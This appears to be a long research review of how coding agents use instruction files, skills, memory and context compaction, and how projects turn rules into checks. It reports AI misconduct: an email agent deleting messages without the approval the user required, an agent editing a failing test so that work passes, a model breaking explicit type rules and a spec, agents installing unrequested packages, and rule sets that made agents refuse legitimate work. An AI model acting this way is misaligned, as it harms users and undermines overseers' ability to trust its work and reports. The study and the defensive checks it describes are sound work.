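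Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, seem to disagree. They attribute 65.7% of the cases they classified to skills that gave the agent a steady procedure to follow, and only 4.5% to skills that supplied missing facts. But a procedure can also include steps the model wouldn't have written itself, such as rendering the sample invoices before comparing them. Jiang and colleagues also studied skills drawn from agents' own earlier work, which probably contain less outside knowledge than skills written by an expert.

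Guo and colleagues used their finding to improve a skill without rewriting it. They tagged the passages that a model hadn't produced in any of its ten attempts and used an added note to ask the agent to include them in its plan. The pass rate rose by 4.8 points on average, but for four of the six models the gain was at most three of the 87 tasks.

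## Working memory within and between sessions

Whatever an agent reads stays in its context window until the harness removes it, so a long task can outgrow the window. In *Context engineering*, an Anthropic tutorial, Isabella He (2026) had an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare eight reviews of species used in research on ageing, each about 41,000 tokens long. By the end, the context held 335,279 tokens, 96% of them from the reviews. The agent could finish because the model has a million-token window. With a 200,000-token window, the provider would have rejected its fourth request. Models also recall details less accurately as the window fills, so a larger window doesn't fully solve the problem.

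### Compaction

Compaction replaces the conversation so far with a summary. In Anthropic's version, it works like this:

1. The conversation passes a set size, by default 150,000 tokens.
2. The model summarises everything in it, including the user's messages, its own replies, the tool results and any earlier summary.
3. The provider drops the original messages, and the agent continues from the summary.

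In the tutorial's test, the summary had 2,783 tokens, less than 1% of what it replaced, and the agent completed the task. A script then searched the summary for six details. It found three central facts, such as the lifespan of a worm, but none of three figures from the appendix tables. This was a rough check on a single run. The script counted the worm's lifespan as present if "18" appeared anywhere in the summary.

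What survives summarization depends partly on the prompt used to generate the summary. Anthropic's default prompt calls for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but doesn't specifically mention restrictions set by the user. Developers can write their own prompt, but it replaces the default completely, so it also has to cover the state of the work and the next steps.

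After compaction, the agent keeps the five files it accessed most recently along with the summary, according to Agentic AI's *Anthropic Context Engineering*. Anthropic's documentation adds that Claude Code rereads the root CLAUDE.md from disk, but reloads an instruction file in a subfolder only when the agent next reads a file there. An instruction that the user typed into the chat is not reloaded from disk, so it remains in context only if the summary includes it.

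### An instruction lost in an email clean-up

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, described on X how her agent lost such an instruction. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can work in their email account. She had asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. The agent started deleting emails anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

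Yue wrote that the same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her original instruction. The failure probably went as follows:

1. Yue's message gave the agent a task (review the inbox) and a constraint (wait for approval).
2. The emails it read filled the context window.
3. The summary kept the task but left out the constraint.
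4. The agent continued with what now looked like an ordinary clean-up.

Yue's explanation fits how compaction works, but confirming it would require reading the summary. An agent can also break a rule that is still in its context, as in TechTrenches' example of the three type rules.

The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so it couldn't have exposed this problem. Putting the constraint in a file that the harness reloads would have kept it in the context, though the agent might still have ignored it. Requiring approval in the harness for each deletion, or denying the agent permission to delete, would have protected the emails whatever the summary contained.

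### Clearing old tool results

Clearing removes less than compaction. The harness replaces old tool results with a short placeholder but leaves the user's messages, the agent's replies and the record of each tool call. The agent can still see that it opened a file and can open it again. Some results are harder to recover, such as the error message from a test that ran before the code changed.

In the tutorial's test, clearing older tool results cut the peak context from 335,279 tokens to 173,137. The agent didn't reopen any reviews, so it had to rely on its notes for the ones that had been cleared. The context stayed fairly large because the harness kept the latest tool results, which were full reviews.

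Clearing requires no summary, but it changes earlier text, which breaks the prompt cache from that point on. Isabella He therefore recommends clearing a large amount at once. Suppose the context holds 100,000 tokens, the cleared results are near the start, and cache prices are as in the earlier example (1.25 to store, 0.1 to read):

```
Clearing 20,000 tokens
  Extra cost now:  1.25 × 80,000 − 0.1 × 100,000 = 90,000
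  Saved per call:  0.1 × 20,000                  =  2,000
  Pays for itself after 45 more calls

Clearing 60,000 tokens
  Extra cost now:  1.25 × 40,000 − 0.1 × 100,000 = 40,000
  Saved per call:  0.1 × 60,000                  =  6,000
  Pays for itself after 7 more calls

(costs in tokens at full price)
```

A harness can also keep large tool results out of the context from the start. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose context keeps growing, includes a method in which the model writes a program that calls the tools and processes their output. Only the program's final result enters the context.

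### Notes and sub-agents

An agent can also write down what it will need later. Anthropic's memory tool lets the model create, read and edit files in a separate folder. The tool comes with an instruction to check the folder first and assume the context could be reset at any moment. According to Agentic AI, a Claude agent playing Pokémon used notes to keep precise tallies over thousands of steps.

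Notes can restore details that compaction removes. When the tutorial combined compaction, clearing and notes, the agent reopened its file on the first four reviews right after compaction and recovered about 2,400 tokens. The harness should exempt the memory tool from clearing, or the agent may lose track of what it has just saved.

According to Anthropic, a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens in its own context window but often returns a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The main agent may be unable to tell if the summary left out something important. Agentic AI's *Common Strategies for Context Management* describes one remedy, in which sub-agents save their full output elsewhere and return a reference to it.

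| Technique | What the agent keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction | A summary of the whole conversation | Exact wording and anything the summary omits |
| Clearing | Messages, tool calls and recent results | Old results, unless it can repeat the call |
| Notes | The exact text it saved | Anything it didn't write down, once that leaves the context |
| Sub-agents | The sub-agent's summary | The rest of the sub-agent's work, unless saved elsewhere |

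### Memory between sessions

Of these techniques, only notes also help when a new session starts with an empty context window. Besides CLAUDE.md, Claude Code has an "auto memory" in which Claude records build commands, debugging insights and preferences it has learned from corrections.

The tutorial tested how much reading such notes save. In one session the agent wrote about 3,000 tokens of notes on four of the species, and in the next it had to compare all eight. With the notes, it read four reviews and its context peaked at 172,623 tokens, compared with eight reviews and 333,977 tokens without them. Each setup ran once, and the tutorial did not compare the quality of the answers.

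A saved note can become wrong when the project changes. GitHub Copilot stores each memory with citations to the code that supports it, and the agent checks that code before using the memory to see whether it still holds. In the invoice project, a memory that amounts are in whole cents could cite the function `to_cents`. Citations work less well for a rule such as asking a maintainer before adding a dependency, because there may be no code that shows whether the rule still applies.

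### Adding to notes without rewriting them

When a model tidies its accumulated notes by rewriting the whole file, the agent can become less accurate. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which the model rewrites its notes as it works through a series of tasks. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60, and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any notes.

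The example shows one bad step, not the method's usual result. In the paper's main results, Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 65.5%, while the agent without notes scored 63.7% on the same test. Guo and colleagues found that skills got worse over thirty rewrites, which is broader evidence that rewriting can lose useful text.

Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) keeps the notes as a list of separate items. Each has an identifier, a short piece of advice, and counts of how often it helped or did harm. The list grows as follows:

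1. **Generate.** The model attempts a task using the list and marks which items were useful or misleading.
2. **Reflect.** In a separate role, the model examines the attempt and its outcome and draws lessons from them.
3. **Curate.** In another role, it turns the lessons into a few new or changed items.
4. **Merge.** An ordinary program adds the new items and updates the existing ones in place. It also removes near-duplicates, either after each update or when the list no longer fits in the context window.

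Because no model rewrites the full list, a single bad update can't replace it with a short summary.

Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 for all the roles. After learning from a set of training tasks, the agent's average AppWorld score rose from 42.4% to 59.4%. It still reached 57.2% when it learned only from what happened as its code ran, without seeing the correct answers. A simpler version, without the separate reflection role or repeated passes over the training tasks, scored 55.1%, keeping about three quarters of the gain.

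The method depends on reliable feedback. When the agent worked through financial tasks without access to the correct answers, its accuracy at labelling terms in company reports fell from 70.7% to 67.3%, although it improved at calculations. A coding agent can often learn from test results, but it gets much weaker feedback on goals such as making the code easier to understand.

### Turning failures into rules

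Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, derived rules from recorded failures of coding agents. In one of their examples, the user asks an agent to fix a bug without changing the tests, but the agent changes the failing test instead. The resulting rule looks like this, slightly shortened:

```
When:     the task is to fix the code, and a test exposes the bug
Do not:   change the test to get around the failure
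Unless:   the task explicitly asks for a correction to the test
Instead:  fix the code and run the test again
```

The "unless" line allows legitimate changes to tests, and the "instead" line gives the agent a way to continue. Each rule also specifies the stage of work it applies to.

Dai and Wang condensed 461 failures into 15 such rules. They packaged these as skills and ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 other tasks, three times with the rules and three times without.

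| Outcome | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Did something it shouldn't have | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Completed all legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Succeeded in every respect | 21.7% | 35.0% |

Every task contained a step designed to provoke a failure, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. All the runs used the same project, a Python library called Click, and the reviewers could tell which runs had the rules. The fall in completed work could be due to chance, but the rise in unnecessary refusals is too large for that. Dai and Wang didn't compare their rules with plain prohibitions, so the study can't show whether the "unless" and "instead" lines made a difference.

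### Searching for rules by trial and error

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents*, improve a rules file without analysing failures. Their system, RuleEvolve, starts with five versions of the file. A model writes 20 variations on them, the agent tries the candidates on a small batch of programming tasks, and the system keeps the five that score best. It repeats this ten times.

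The score rises as the code gets shorter and falls if the pass rate drops below what the agent achieves without rules. At the chosen setting, losing one percentage point of the pass rate lowers the score as much as adding 30 characters of code.

The researchers tested RuleEvolve with GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.3-Codex and Qwen-Coder-30B in two agent frameworks. The code usually became shorter while the pass rate held steady or rose. Over ten repetitions with GPT-4.1-mini, the evolved rules shortened the code by 23% and left the average pass rate unchanged at 50.2%. On 100 tasks from real repositories, the same model solved 34 with evolved rules, 33 with no rules and 19 with a public rules file.

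Some of the reduction came from deleting documentation. The share of code with docstrings, short descriptions of what each part does, fell from 47% to 1%. Documentation earned no points, and its characters lowered the agent's score, so the search favoured rules that left it out.

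## What projects tell their agents

Instruction files mix facts about a project with rules for working on it. Zarzycki, whose census provided the adoption figures for popular GitHub repositories, also divided the text of those repositories' AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files into 341,852 statements. On average, 52.6% of a repository's statements were rules, 29.8% were descriptions, and 17.6% were references, such as a command or a pointer to another document. Of the repositories with a file, 98.2% had at least one rule.

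### How Zarzycki coded the statements

Language models did most of the reading:

1. Claude Haiku 5.5 split each file into statements, each with one claim or one instruction.
2. Claude Sonnet 5.5 coded the statements in 1,198 files. It gave each one a subject from a list of 57, grouped into ten areas, and recorded whether it was a rule, how binding it was, and whether it came with a reason.
3. Zarzycki took the 992 repositories that Sonnet had coded completely and weighted them to represent all repositories with a file.
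4. As a check, he coded 60 statements himself before seeing the models' answers.

In the invoice file, "Turns shop orders into PDF invoices" is a description, and "Store amounts of money as whole cents" is a rule about code conventions. The line about `make test-unit` is harder to classify because it concerns both testing and the build system. Zarzycki and the models chose the same subject area for only 43% to 50% of the 60 statements, depending on the model. They agreed more often on whether a statement was a description or a rule, at 82% to 83% once references were left out. But Zarzycki tended to label a list of commands with comments as a rule, while the models labeled it as a reference, so his labels would probably put the share of rules above 52.6%.

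The models agreed with each other much more than with the human coder. They all come from Anthropic and may interpret statements similarly, so their agreement doesn't show that people would sort the statements the same way. With only one human coder, the study also can't show how often two people would agree. Its ranking of subjects is therefore only a rough guide.

### What the rules cover

| Subject area | Repositories with a rule on it | With any statement on it |
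|---|---|---|
| Code conventions and quality | 74.4% | 77.0% |
| Build, environment and delivery | 72.6% | 87.6% |
| Agent workflow and conduct | 67.3% | 68.5% |
| Documentation | 61.7% | 77.3% |
| Testing | 60.2% | 76.7% |
| Version control and collaboration | 58.0% | 60.9% |
| Project knowledge | 54.3% | 86.2% |
| Technical domains | 53.2% | 61.6% |
| Agent tooling | 22.6% | 29.1% |

Among specific subjects, rules about checking work before declaring it done were the most common, appearing in 49.7% of repositories. Rules about writing tests appeared in 48.2%, and rules about maintaining the instruction files in 44.3%. No specific subject appeared in half of the repositories, so projects share broad concerns more than particular requirements.

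The contents of instruction files also vary with the kind of project. Files for projects in compiled languages, whose code must be translated into a program before it runs, more often include build and run instructions. Files for projects with more commits (saved changes) in the past year more often cover version control and the agent's workflow, and less often give background on the project.

For a few subjects, Zarzycki had Haiku list exactly what the rules require. The resulting counts cover all the files but are not corrected for Haiku's errors. Among files with rules on describing a pull request (a proposed change that others review), 27.2% required a test plan or evidence of checking. Among files with rules on commit messages, 36.7% required a standard format called Conventional Commits.

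Rules on writing tests most often required new tests with a change (28.2%). Only 4.9% of the files with such rules prohibited skipping, weakening or deleting tests, which Dai and Wang's example rule was meant to prevent. Projects sometimes give opposite instructions. Among files with rules on code review, 7.0% included an instruction for reviewers to check style and 7.7% included an instruction not to.

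### Prohibitions and missing reasons

Zarzycki calls any statement with binding force, from a strict obligation to a permission, a directive. Prohibitions made up 15.8% of the directives in an average repository, although 77.8% of repositories had at least one prohibition. Most directives were plain instructions such as "Run the linter", with no "must" or "never". Some prohibitions only state a convention, so the number of prohibitions doesn't show how many constraints projects set.

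The models found no stated reason in 74.0% of directives. Most repositories included an explanation for at least one rule, but only 10.8% included an incident or other evidence to support any of their rules. A rule without a reason is shorter but harder to delete, because a later maintainer can't tell from it whether the original problem still exists. Zarzycki leaves open whether reasons change what agents do.

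Projects are better at being specific. Only 3.5% of directives were vague, and more than half of the repositories tied at least one rule to a point in the workflow, such as before a commit. A similar share stated at least one exception.

### Comparison with a study from 2025

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories where agents had already contributed code. Two researchers sorted the contents of 332 files into 16 types, and a third resolved their disagreements. Testing appeared in 75.9% of the files, details of how to write the code in 70.8%, and architecture in 68.1%. Security appeared in 14.8% and performance in 14.5%. The researchers concluded that developers use these files to make agents functional but include few safeguards to ensure that the agents' code is secure or fast.

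Zarzycki applied the same 16 types to his files. His model assigned them more freely than the human coders had, so he measured its error rates on the older study's files and corrected for them:

```
corrected share = (labelled share + specificity − 1)
                  / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

sensitivity: share of files with the type that the model labels
specificity: share of files without it that the model leaves alone

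Illustration: the model labels 42% of files, with
sensitivity 90% and specificity 80%
(0.42 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.22 / 0.70 ≈ 31%
```

The 2025 column below leaves out Copilot's files, so it differs slightly from the figures above.

| Type of content | 2025 study | Census before correction | Census after correction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's role and behaviour | 22% | 72.5% | 71% (59–92) |
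| Documentation and references | 29% | 83.7% | 72% (62–85) |
| Security | 17% | 41.8% | 28% (22–33) |
| Performance | 13% | 32.3% | 15% (8–21) |
| Testing | 83% | 80.4% | 67% (51–75) |
| Building and running | 71% | 78.5% | 49% (27–61) |

The share of projects with build instructions appears to fall only after the correction; the uncorrected share is higher than in 2025. The differences in the first two rows are large with or without the correction. They may partly reflect teams learning what agents get wrong, but the samples also differ. The 2025 study accepted repositories with five stars, while the census required 1,000, and Zarzycki found that more popular projects more often have rules on pull requests or AI contributions. Neither study compared the same projects across the two years, so none of these differences proves a change.

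Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues examined file histories, which give better evidence of change over time. Developers had edited 59% to 67% of the files after creating them, depending on the format. In a sample of 100 later edits, 66 added instructions, 32 reworded existing ones and 19 removed some.

In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) counted individual rules instead of files. They manually sorted 7,310 rules from 83 projects built with AI code editors such as Cursor. Of these rules, 26.3% were about writing code, 26.0% about workflow and project management, 18.6% about architecture and design, 17.7% about quality assurance, and 11.5% about the agent's own behaviour.

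Security accounted for 4.0% of the rules, which is compatible with the 2025 study's finding that 14.8% of files covered it. A file with one security rule among 25 counts as covering security, though that rule is only 4% of its rules. The projects also differ from those in the census. About half had a single developer, and 60% had fewer than 50 commits.

Cai and colleagues also looked at why developers change rules. Among the 504 changes where the commit record made the reason clear, the most common reasons were extending the rules to new parts of the project (29%) and adding background (27%). Only 6% of the changes corrected a mistake by the agent.

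### Goals and values

Some instructions concern values as well as working code. Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026), in *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*, searched for such instructions, inspected 25 repositories and chose six examples. One file includes the instruction to "follow all guidelines for ethical AI", which the researchers consider too vague to show what the agent should do differently. A much more concrete file, in GitHub's `awesome-copilot` repository, contains a list of names from several cultures and an instruction to test whether people with the same qualifications but different names get different outcomes.

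In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) used two open-weight models to search 40,079 configuration files from 8,893 repositories for text that matched Australia's eight AI ethics principles. They checked samples of the results by hand. Of the 20,210 context files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, 37.1% had at least one match.

| Principle | Share of context files | Typical instruction |
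|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 17.0% | Ask a person before pushing or deleting anything |
| Privacy and security | 16.7% | Keep passwords and keys out of commits and logs |
| Transparency | 14.3% | Explain changes and report what failed |
| Reliability and safety | 13.0% | Run the required checks and avoid irreversible steps |
| Fairness | 6.2% | Make text translatable and pages accessible |
| Human-centred values | 0.8% | Keep the user's intent and style |
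| Wellbeing | 0.6% | Spare maintainers extra work and use computing sparingly |
| Contestability | 0.5% | Report judgement calls so that the user can overrule them |

(The typical instructions come from a closer reading of 679 files, including skills and other formats.)

The percentages count instructions regardless of motive, so a team that keeps passwords out of its commits may just be following normal security practice. The 16.7% for privacy and security is close to the 2025 study's 14.8% for security and well below the census's 28%, even though Gao and colleagues collected their files in August 2026. This suggests that the popularity of the census's projects explains its higher figure more than the passage of time does, although the definitions differ too much to be sure.

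Instructions on autonomy mostly protect the user's ideas and choices. One product-planning skill contains the line "Discovery pulls the user's vision out; it does not insert yours". Instructions on contestability often apply to agents that review other people's code. One such agent must begin every review with a notice that its findings are "not the final word". Few files mention sustainability. One that does includes a note that every call to the model uses electricity as well as money.

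Gao and colleagues closely read 93 files that address fairness. They found many instructions on translation, screen readers and contrast, but none on discrimination or bias, even though the Australian definition of fairness covers unfair discrimination. Such instructions do exist, such as the name test in `awesome-copilot`, but Treude and colleagues found that one by looking for them. If even one in thirty fairness files dealt with discrimination, a random sample of 93 would miss them all only about 4% of the time. They are therefore probably rarer than that, unless the models systematically overlooked them.

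The instructions that Gao and colleagues read mostly concern people close to the code. Developers, maintainers or members of the project's community appeared in 57% of the samples, while end users or society appeared in only 20%. Accountability usually meant that the agent needed approval before acting, which 57 of 95 files required. Only 15 required a person to review its output.

Some of these instructions express personal preferences, while others set organisational policy or serve wider social values. A line in one of Treude and colleagues' examples tells the agent to avoid "moral lectures or unsolicited opinions", a personal preference that affects little beyond the conversation between the agent and its user. As a matter of policy, one project in Gao and colleagues' sample allows an agent to open at most ten pull requests a day for each person running it, so that human reviewers can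 keep up. The name test serves a wider social value, because the people it protects may never see the repository.

Most directives come without a reason, so outsiders and agents usually can't tell from the text alone which of these a rule is. For example, a company might require accessible pages out of conviction, because a customer asked, or to comply with the law. Not knowing the reason could matter when the agent has to decide how far a rule applies to a case its author didn't foresee.

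### Whether to credit the AI

Projects disagree about whether to disclose an agent's involvement. Many agents can add a trailer, a line at the end of a commit message, that names the agent as co-author. Of the repositories with rules on commit messages, 7.5% prohibited crediting an AI, while about half as many required it. But of the repositories with rules on pull request descriptions, more required disclosure (5.8%) than prohibited it (1.9%).

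Zarzycki found that prohibitions on AI attribution and requirements to disclose AI use came mostly from different projects, though a project could consistently have both by keeping AI credit out of the commit history and requiring a note for the reviewer. Gao and colleagues found the same split in a much smaller group of 15 files that addressed credit, six of which told the agent to leave it out. One has the line "Nothing carries AI attribution".

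These counts may exaggerate the opposition to crediting AI in commits. Some harnesses add the trailer by default, so only teams that don't want it need to write a rule. The counts also cover few teams, since most projects have no rule on the subject.

### Who writes the files

The disagreement over trailers makes it harder to tell who wrote the instruction files, because a trailer is one of the few signs that an agent took part. Zarzycki combined trailers and other signatures in the commit history with traces in the text, some of which come from `/init`, a command that has the harness draft an instruction file.

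| Trace | Share of repositories with a file |
|---|---|
| Signature of an `/init` command | 15.8% |
| Block that a framework or tool inserted | 1.6% |
| Paragraph shared word for word with at least two other owners' files | 3.4% |
| File created in a commit marked as AI-assisted | 17.7% |
| Any trace in the text, or creation in a marked commit | 33.1% |
| Edited after creation | 81.8% |
| Edited after creation in a commit marked as AI-assisted | 36.4% |

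In 44 repositories, the Next.js development server inserted a block that warns the agent about outdated training data, the problem Vercel's tests examined. Another 32 repositories contain text from the same set of guidelines on how coding agents should behave.

Agents may have helped write the remaining two thirds too. An agent can draft a file without leaving a trace, and a project that prohibits commit trailers removes the main evidence of an agent's involvement. The method also detects some tools better than others. Claude Code's `/init` leaves a fixed opening line, while Codex's leaves only a recognisable set of headings. Conversely, a marked commit may contain text that a developer dictated or rewrote, so the mark doesn't show who chose the rules.

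A survey by Cai and colleagues suggests that the traces miss a lot of AI-generated rules. Of 99 developers who had written rules for AI code editors, 71 said they generate rules with AI and then refine them, and 35 said they write rules from scratch (they could choose more than one answer). Only about one in twenty invited developers took part, so the 99 may not be typical.

Developers or their agents seem to edit most drafts from `/init`. They later changed 82.4% of the files with a generator's signature, almost the same share as for files without one. A file that began as a machine's summary of the code may now consist mostly of a team's own rules, so the labels "human-written" and "generated" don't describe many files well.

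## What practitioners report, and the checks they add

Developers who work with agents every day generally think instruction files help, but many also describe rules their agents keep breaking. They rarely count how often a rule applied and how often the agent followed it, so their reports show which failures people notice but not how common those failures are.

### Surveys and interviews

Cai and colleagues surveyed 99 developers about what maintaining their rules had achieved. They invited people who had changed a rule file on GitHub between June 2025 and January 2026, and collected answers until 20 April 2026. Most respondents worked in code editors; 57 used Cursor and 51 used VS Code with Copilot, while only 10 named Claude Code and 7 named Codex.

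| Effect of maintaining the rules | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Clearly better architecture, logic or security | 79.8% |
| More consistent code style | 59.6% |
| Less retyping of instructions, with little change in code quality | 57.6% |
| A more standard workflow | 50.5% |
| Output and behaviour closer to the developer's preferences | 44.4% |
| Rules often ignored, or harmful side effects | 18.2% |

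Respondents could choose several answers, and at least 37 chose both the first and the third, although one describes a clear improvement in the code and the other hardly any. The percentages therefore give only a rough idea of how much rules improve code. The sample also probably includes few developers who tried rule files and gave up on them.

In the survey, 77.8% of respondents said they had changed their rules because the AI made a mistake, but only 6% of the changes that Cai and colleagues could explain from project histories were corrections of this kind. The researchers suggest that developers remember mistakes better than routine additions. Both figures could still be accurate, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of changes. A developer who made twenty changes, only one of them after a mistake, would still count towards the 77.8%. In 22 of the 32 corrections,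 the developer added a new rule instead of editing or deleting an old one, so files tend to grow.

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) studied developers with at least three years of professional experience. Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 developers at work and surveyed 99 others found through AI-related GitHub projects. The observed developers used models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. All but one had agents write code, and nine reviewed every change. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Eighteen survey respondents mentioned standing rules, usually alongside other ways of controlling the agent.

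*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, a 2026 interview study, describes a similar mix of practices. The 17 experienced developers interviewed set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, but tests rarely show whether the agent put a file in the right folder or asked before adding a library.

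Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026, *ZORO*) interviewed ten programmers who regularly use rule files with Claude Code, Cursor, Codex or Cline. The programmers largely believed the files improved their agents' work but couldn't tell which rules were responsible.

### What agents follow and what they ignore

Developers report the most trouble when they give agents broad goals. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 28 respondents considered agents suitable for following well-defined plans, and two considered them unsuitable. For vague or open-ended tasks, no respondents considered them suitable, and seven considered them unsuitable. These answers are about whole tasks, so they may not apply to a single broad instruction in a project instruction file.

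In the project histories, developers rarely changed rules on security or performance, and most of the changes they did make were deletions (13 of 21 for security and 15 of 23 for performance). Cai and colleagues suggest that instructions such as "write secure code" are too abstract for models to follow, and that developers turn to testing tools instead. Developers may also have deleted some of these rules because newer models no longer needed them.

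A goal can become easier to follow when a developer turns it into steps. Huang and colleagues observed one developer who wanted to write tests first and had the agent generate tests for every change. That instruction is easier to check than a general request for reliable code.

Accounts of conventions are more mixed. The technology news site IT Brew quotes McDonald, a practitioner who finds that writing AGENTS.md like a README, the usual introduction to a project, "works perfectly well". A respondent in Huang and colleagues' survey was glad to no longer have to learn a framework's latest conventions, because "the agent reads the latest docs and then is forced to comply".

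Agents repeatedly break other conventions. One programmer interviewed by Ma and colleagues wanted all database access to go through an object-relational mapper, a library that lets code handle database records as ordinary objects. His file stated the rule in several places, but the agent still tried to call the database directly. In November 2026, Sharma wrote that he found it difficult to get agents to follow his rules in projects they hadn't built from scratch. He didn't name the rules or the model. The agents may have been following existing code that did things differently. Huang and colleagues' respondents had similar trouble. Seventeen considered agents unsuitable for working with existing code, and only three considered them suitable.

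The most detailed complaint about constraints is the TechTrenches account of the three type rules that Claude Opus 4.6 broke. The model quoted the rules, then admitted a "direct violation of instructions" and wrote that it had no basis for bypassing them. This admission doesn't explain the failure, because a model asked about an earlier action generates a plausible answer that may not match the real cause.

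On the same day, the agent also departed from a written specification that called for adding a missing identifier to each streamed reply. Instead, it made the app send an extra request to the server after every message. The author returned to Claude Opus 4.5. The undated post also describes three AI review agents that the author had built because the first agent ignored specifications, but violations still got past them every week.

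Agents also do things that nobody requested. Eight of the 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues observed said that agents might create extra files, rewrite whole sections of code or install unnecessary packages. Andrew Southall, who runs an automation firm, tells Codex, "Do not use external libraries unless the request explicitly requires them". In IT Brew's article, he reports no violations, but he also reviews the output and runs the commands in a sandbox.

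### Claims that researchers can test

Complaints probably outnumber reports of success online, because a developer whose agent runs the right test command has little reason to post about it. TechTrenches cites a forum user's estimate that Cursor's rules work 20% to 25% of the time, but that is one person's impression. An agent that breaks rules every week could still have a high compliance rate if the developer runs hundreds of sessions a week with dozens of rules.

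The same few claims recur across these accounts, and each suggests an experiment:

| Claim | Reports behind it | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Agents follow exact commands | 43 respondents in the survey by Huang and colleagues recommended clear context and explicit instructions | Give the same rule as an exact command and as general advice |
| Agents don't follow broad quality goals | Agents struggle with vague tasks, and developers delete abstract rules | Have reviewers compare code written with and without the goal, without knowing which is which |
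| Agents break prohibitions under pressure | The agent that TechTrenches describes forced a conversion to get past an error | Vary how much work the agent saves by breaking the rule |
| Long files dilute rules | OpenAI's team found that agents missed constraints in one big AGENTS.md | Put the same rule in a short file and a long one |
| Agents slip late in a session | Programmers told Ma and colleagues that agents gradually stop following rules | Compare early and late occasions for the same rule |

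The reports don't always agree. Eight of Huang and colleagues' respondents considered agents unsuitable for long sessions or for staying consistent between tasks, while four considered them suitable. Yet 29 said they keep long chats to preserve context, and only three said they keep chats short.

One programmer told Ma and colleagues that when AGENTS.md becomes too bloated, the agent starts "applying things where it shouldn't". A study that counts only broken rules would miss this kind of failure.

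Researchers have begun to measure some of these effects. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined agents' commits and found a sharp split between instructions that agents consistently followed and instructions they never followed. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that common advice, such as keeping CLAUDE.md under about 300 lines, was not based on controlled comparisons.

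### From a sentence to a check

The usual remedy is to turn a rule into something a program can check. TechTrenches writes, "Rules in prompts are requests. Hooks in code are laws." The rule against untyped values, which TypeScript marks as `any` and whose types the compiler doesn't check, can take four forms.

```
1. A sentence in CLAUDE.md
   Never use `any`. If two types don't match, correct
   the declarations.

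2. A linter rule in eslint.config.mjs
   "@typescript-eslint/no-explicit-any": "error"

3. A hook in .claude/settings.json (excerpt)
   "PostToolUse": [{
     "matcher": "Edit|Write",
     "hooks": [{
       "type": "command",
       "command": "npx eslint src >&2 || exit 2"
     }]
   }]

4. A merge check in .github/workflows/lint.yml (excerpt)
   on: pull_request
   ...
     - run: npm ci
     - run: npx eslint --no-inline-config src
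```

The sentence only gives the model an instruction. The linter rule finds every `any` in the code, but only when somebody runs the linter. The hook runs the linter after each edit and passes errors back to the model. It can't prevent the edit, but the agent can correct the code straight away.

The merge check runs on GitHub for every proposed change, whether it came from Claude Code, another harness or a person. If the maintainers make the check required, nobody can merge the change through the normal process until it passes.

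These checks still leave gaps. The linter rule only catches a written `any`, so it would miss a forced conversion such as `reply as Invoice` and the untyped result of `JSON.parse`, a standard function for reading data. A stricter rule could prohibit all forced conversions, but some are legitimate. The merge check ignores comments that turn the linter off for one line, but an agent could still change the linter's settings, so a person should approve any change to them.

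The sentence is still useful because it includes the correct fix. An agent that sees only the linter's error might replace `any` with a forced conversion.

### Generating checks from an instruction file

Writing checks by hand takes time. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, uses models to generate them from an instruction file. The system first rewrites each rule so that it makes sense without the headings around it. "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing", for example, becomes a rule about backend tests only. It then creates one of four kinds of check, which Sharma illustrates with rules from VS Code's instruction file:

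- **Commands.** A small program in place of `npm` blocks `npm run compile` and shows the agent the rule it was about to break.
- **Code patterns.** A linter reports unnecessary parentheses in a function.
- **Structure.** A script reports a new file in a folder that should contain only certain subfolders.
- **Intent.** A model judges whether one component is using another's stored settings, and gives a warning instead of blocking the change.

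ContextCov generated 788 checks for 12 Python projects, and 93 of them (12%) needed a model's judgement. The share is probably higher in ordinary projects, because a model wrote these 12 instruction files and Sharma told it to use only rules that the projects' existing documentation or settings supported.

Sharma then had GPT-5.2 attempt 300 programming tasks. With the instruction file alone, 67.0% of its final changes broke none of the rules that the checks covered. Adding feedback from the checks raised this to 88.3%, and the agent also solved slightly more tasks. However, the same checks provided the feedback and measured the result, which favours ContextCov. Reviewers also examined 384 of the violations that the checks had reported in existing code, and agreed with only 82.8% of them.

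Sharma deliberately interprets unclear rules strictly. For example, if the rule is "Use pnpm", ContextCov blocks three other package managers throughout the project, even if one folder needs one of them. The developer then has to clarify the rule or add an exception.

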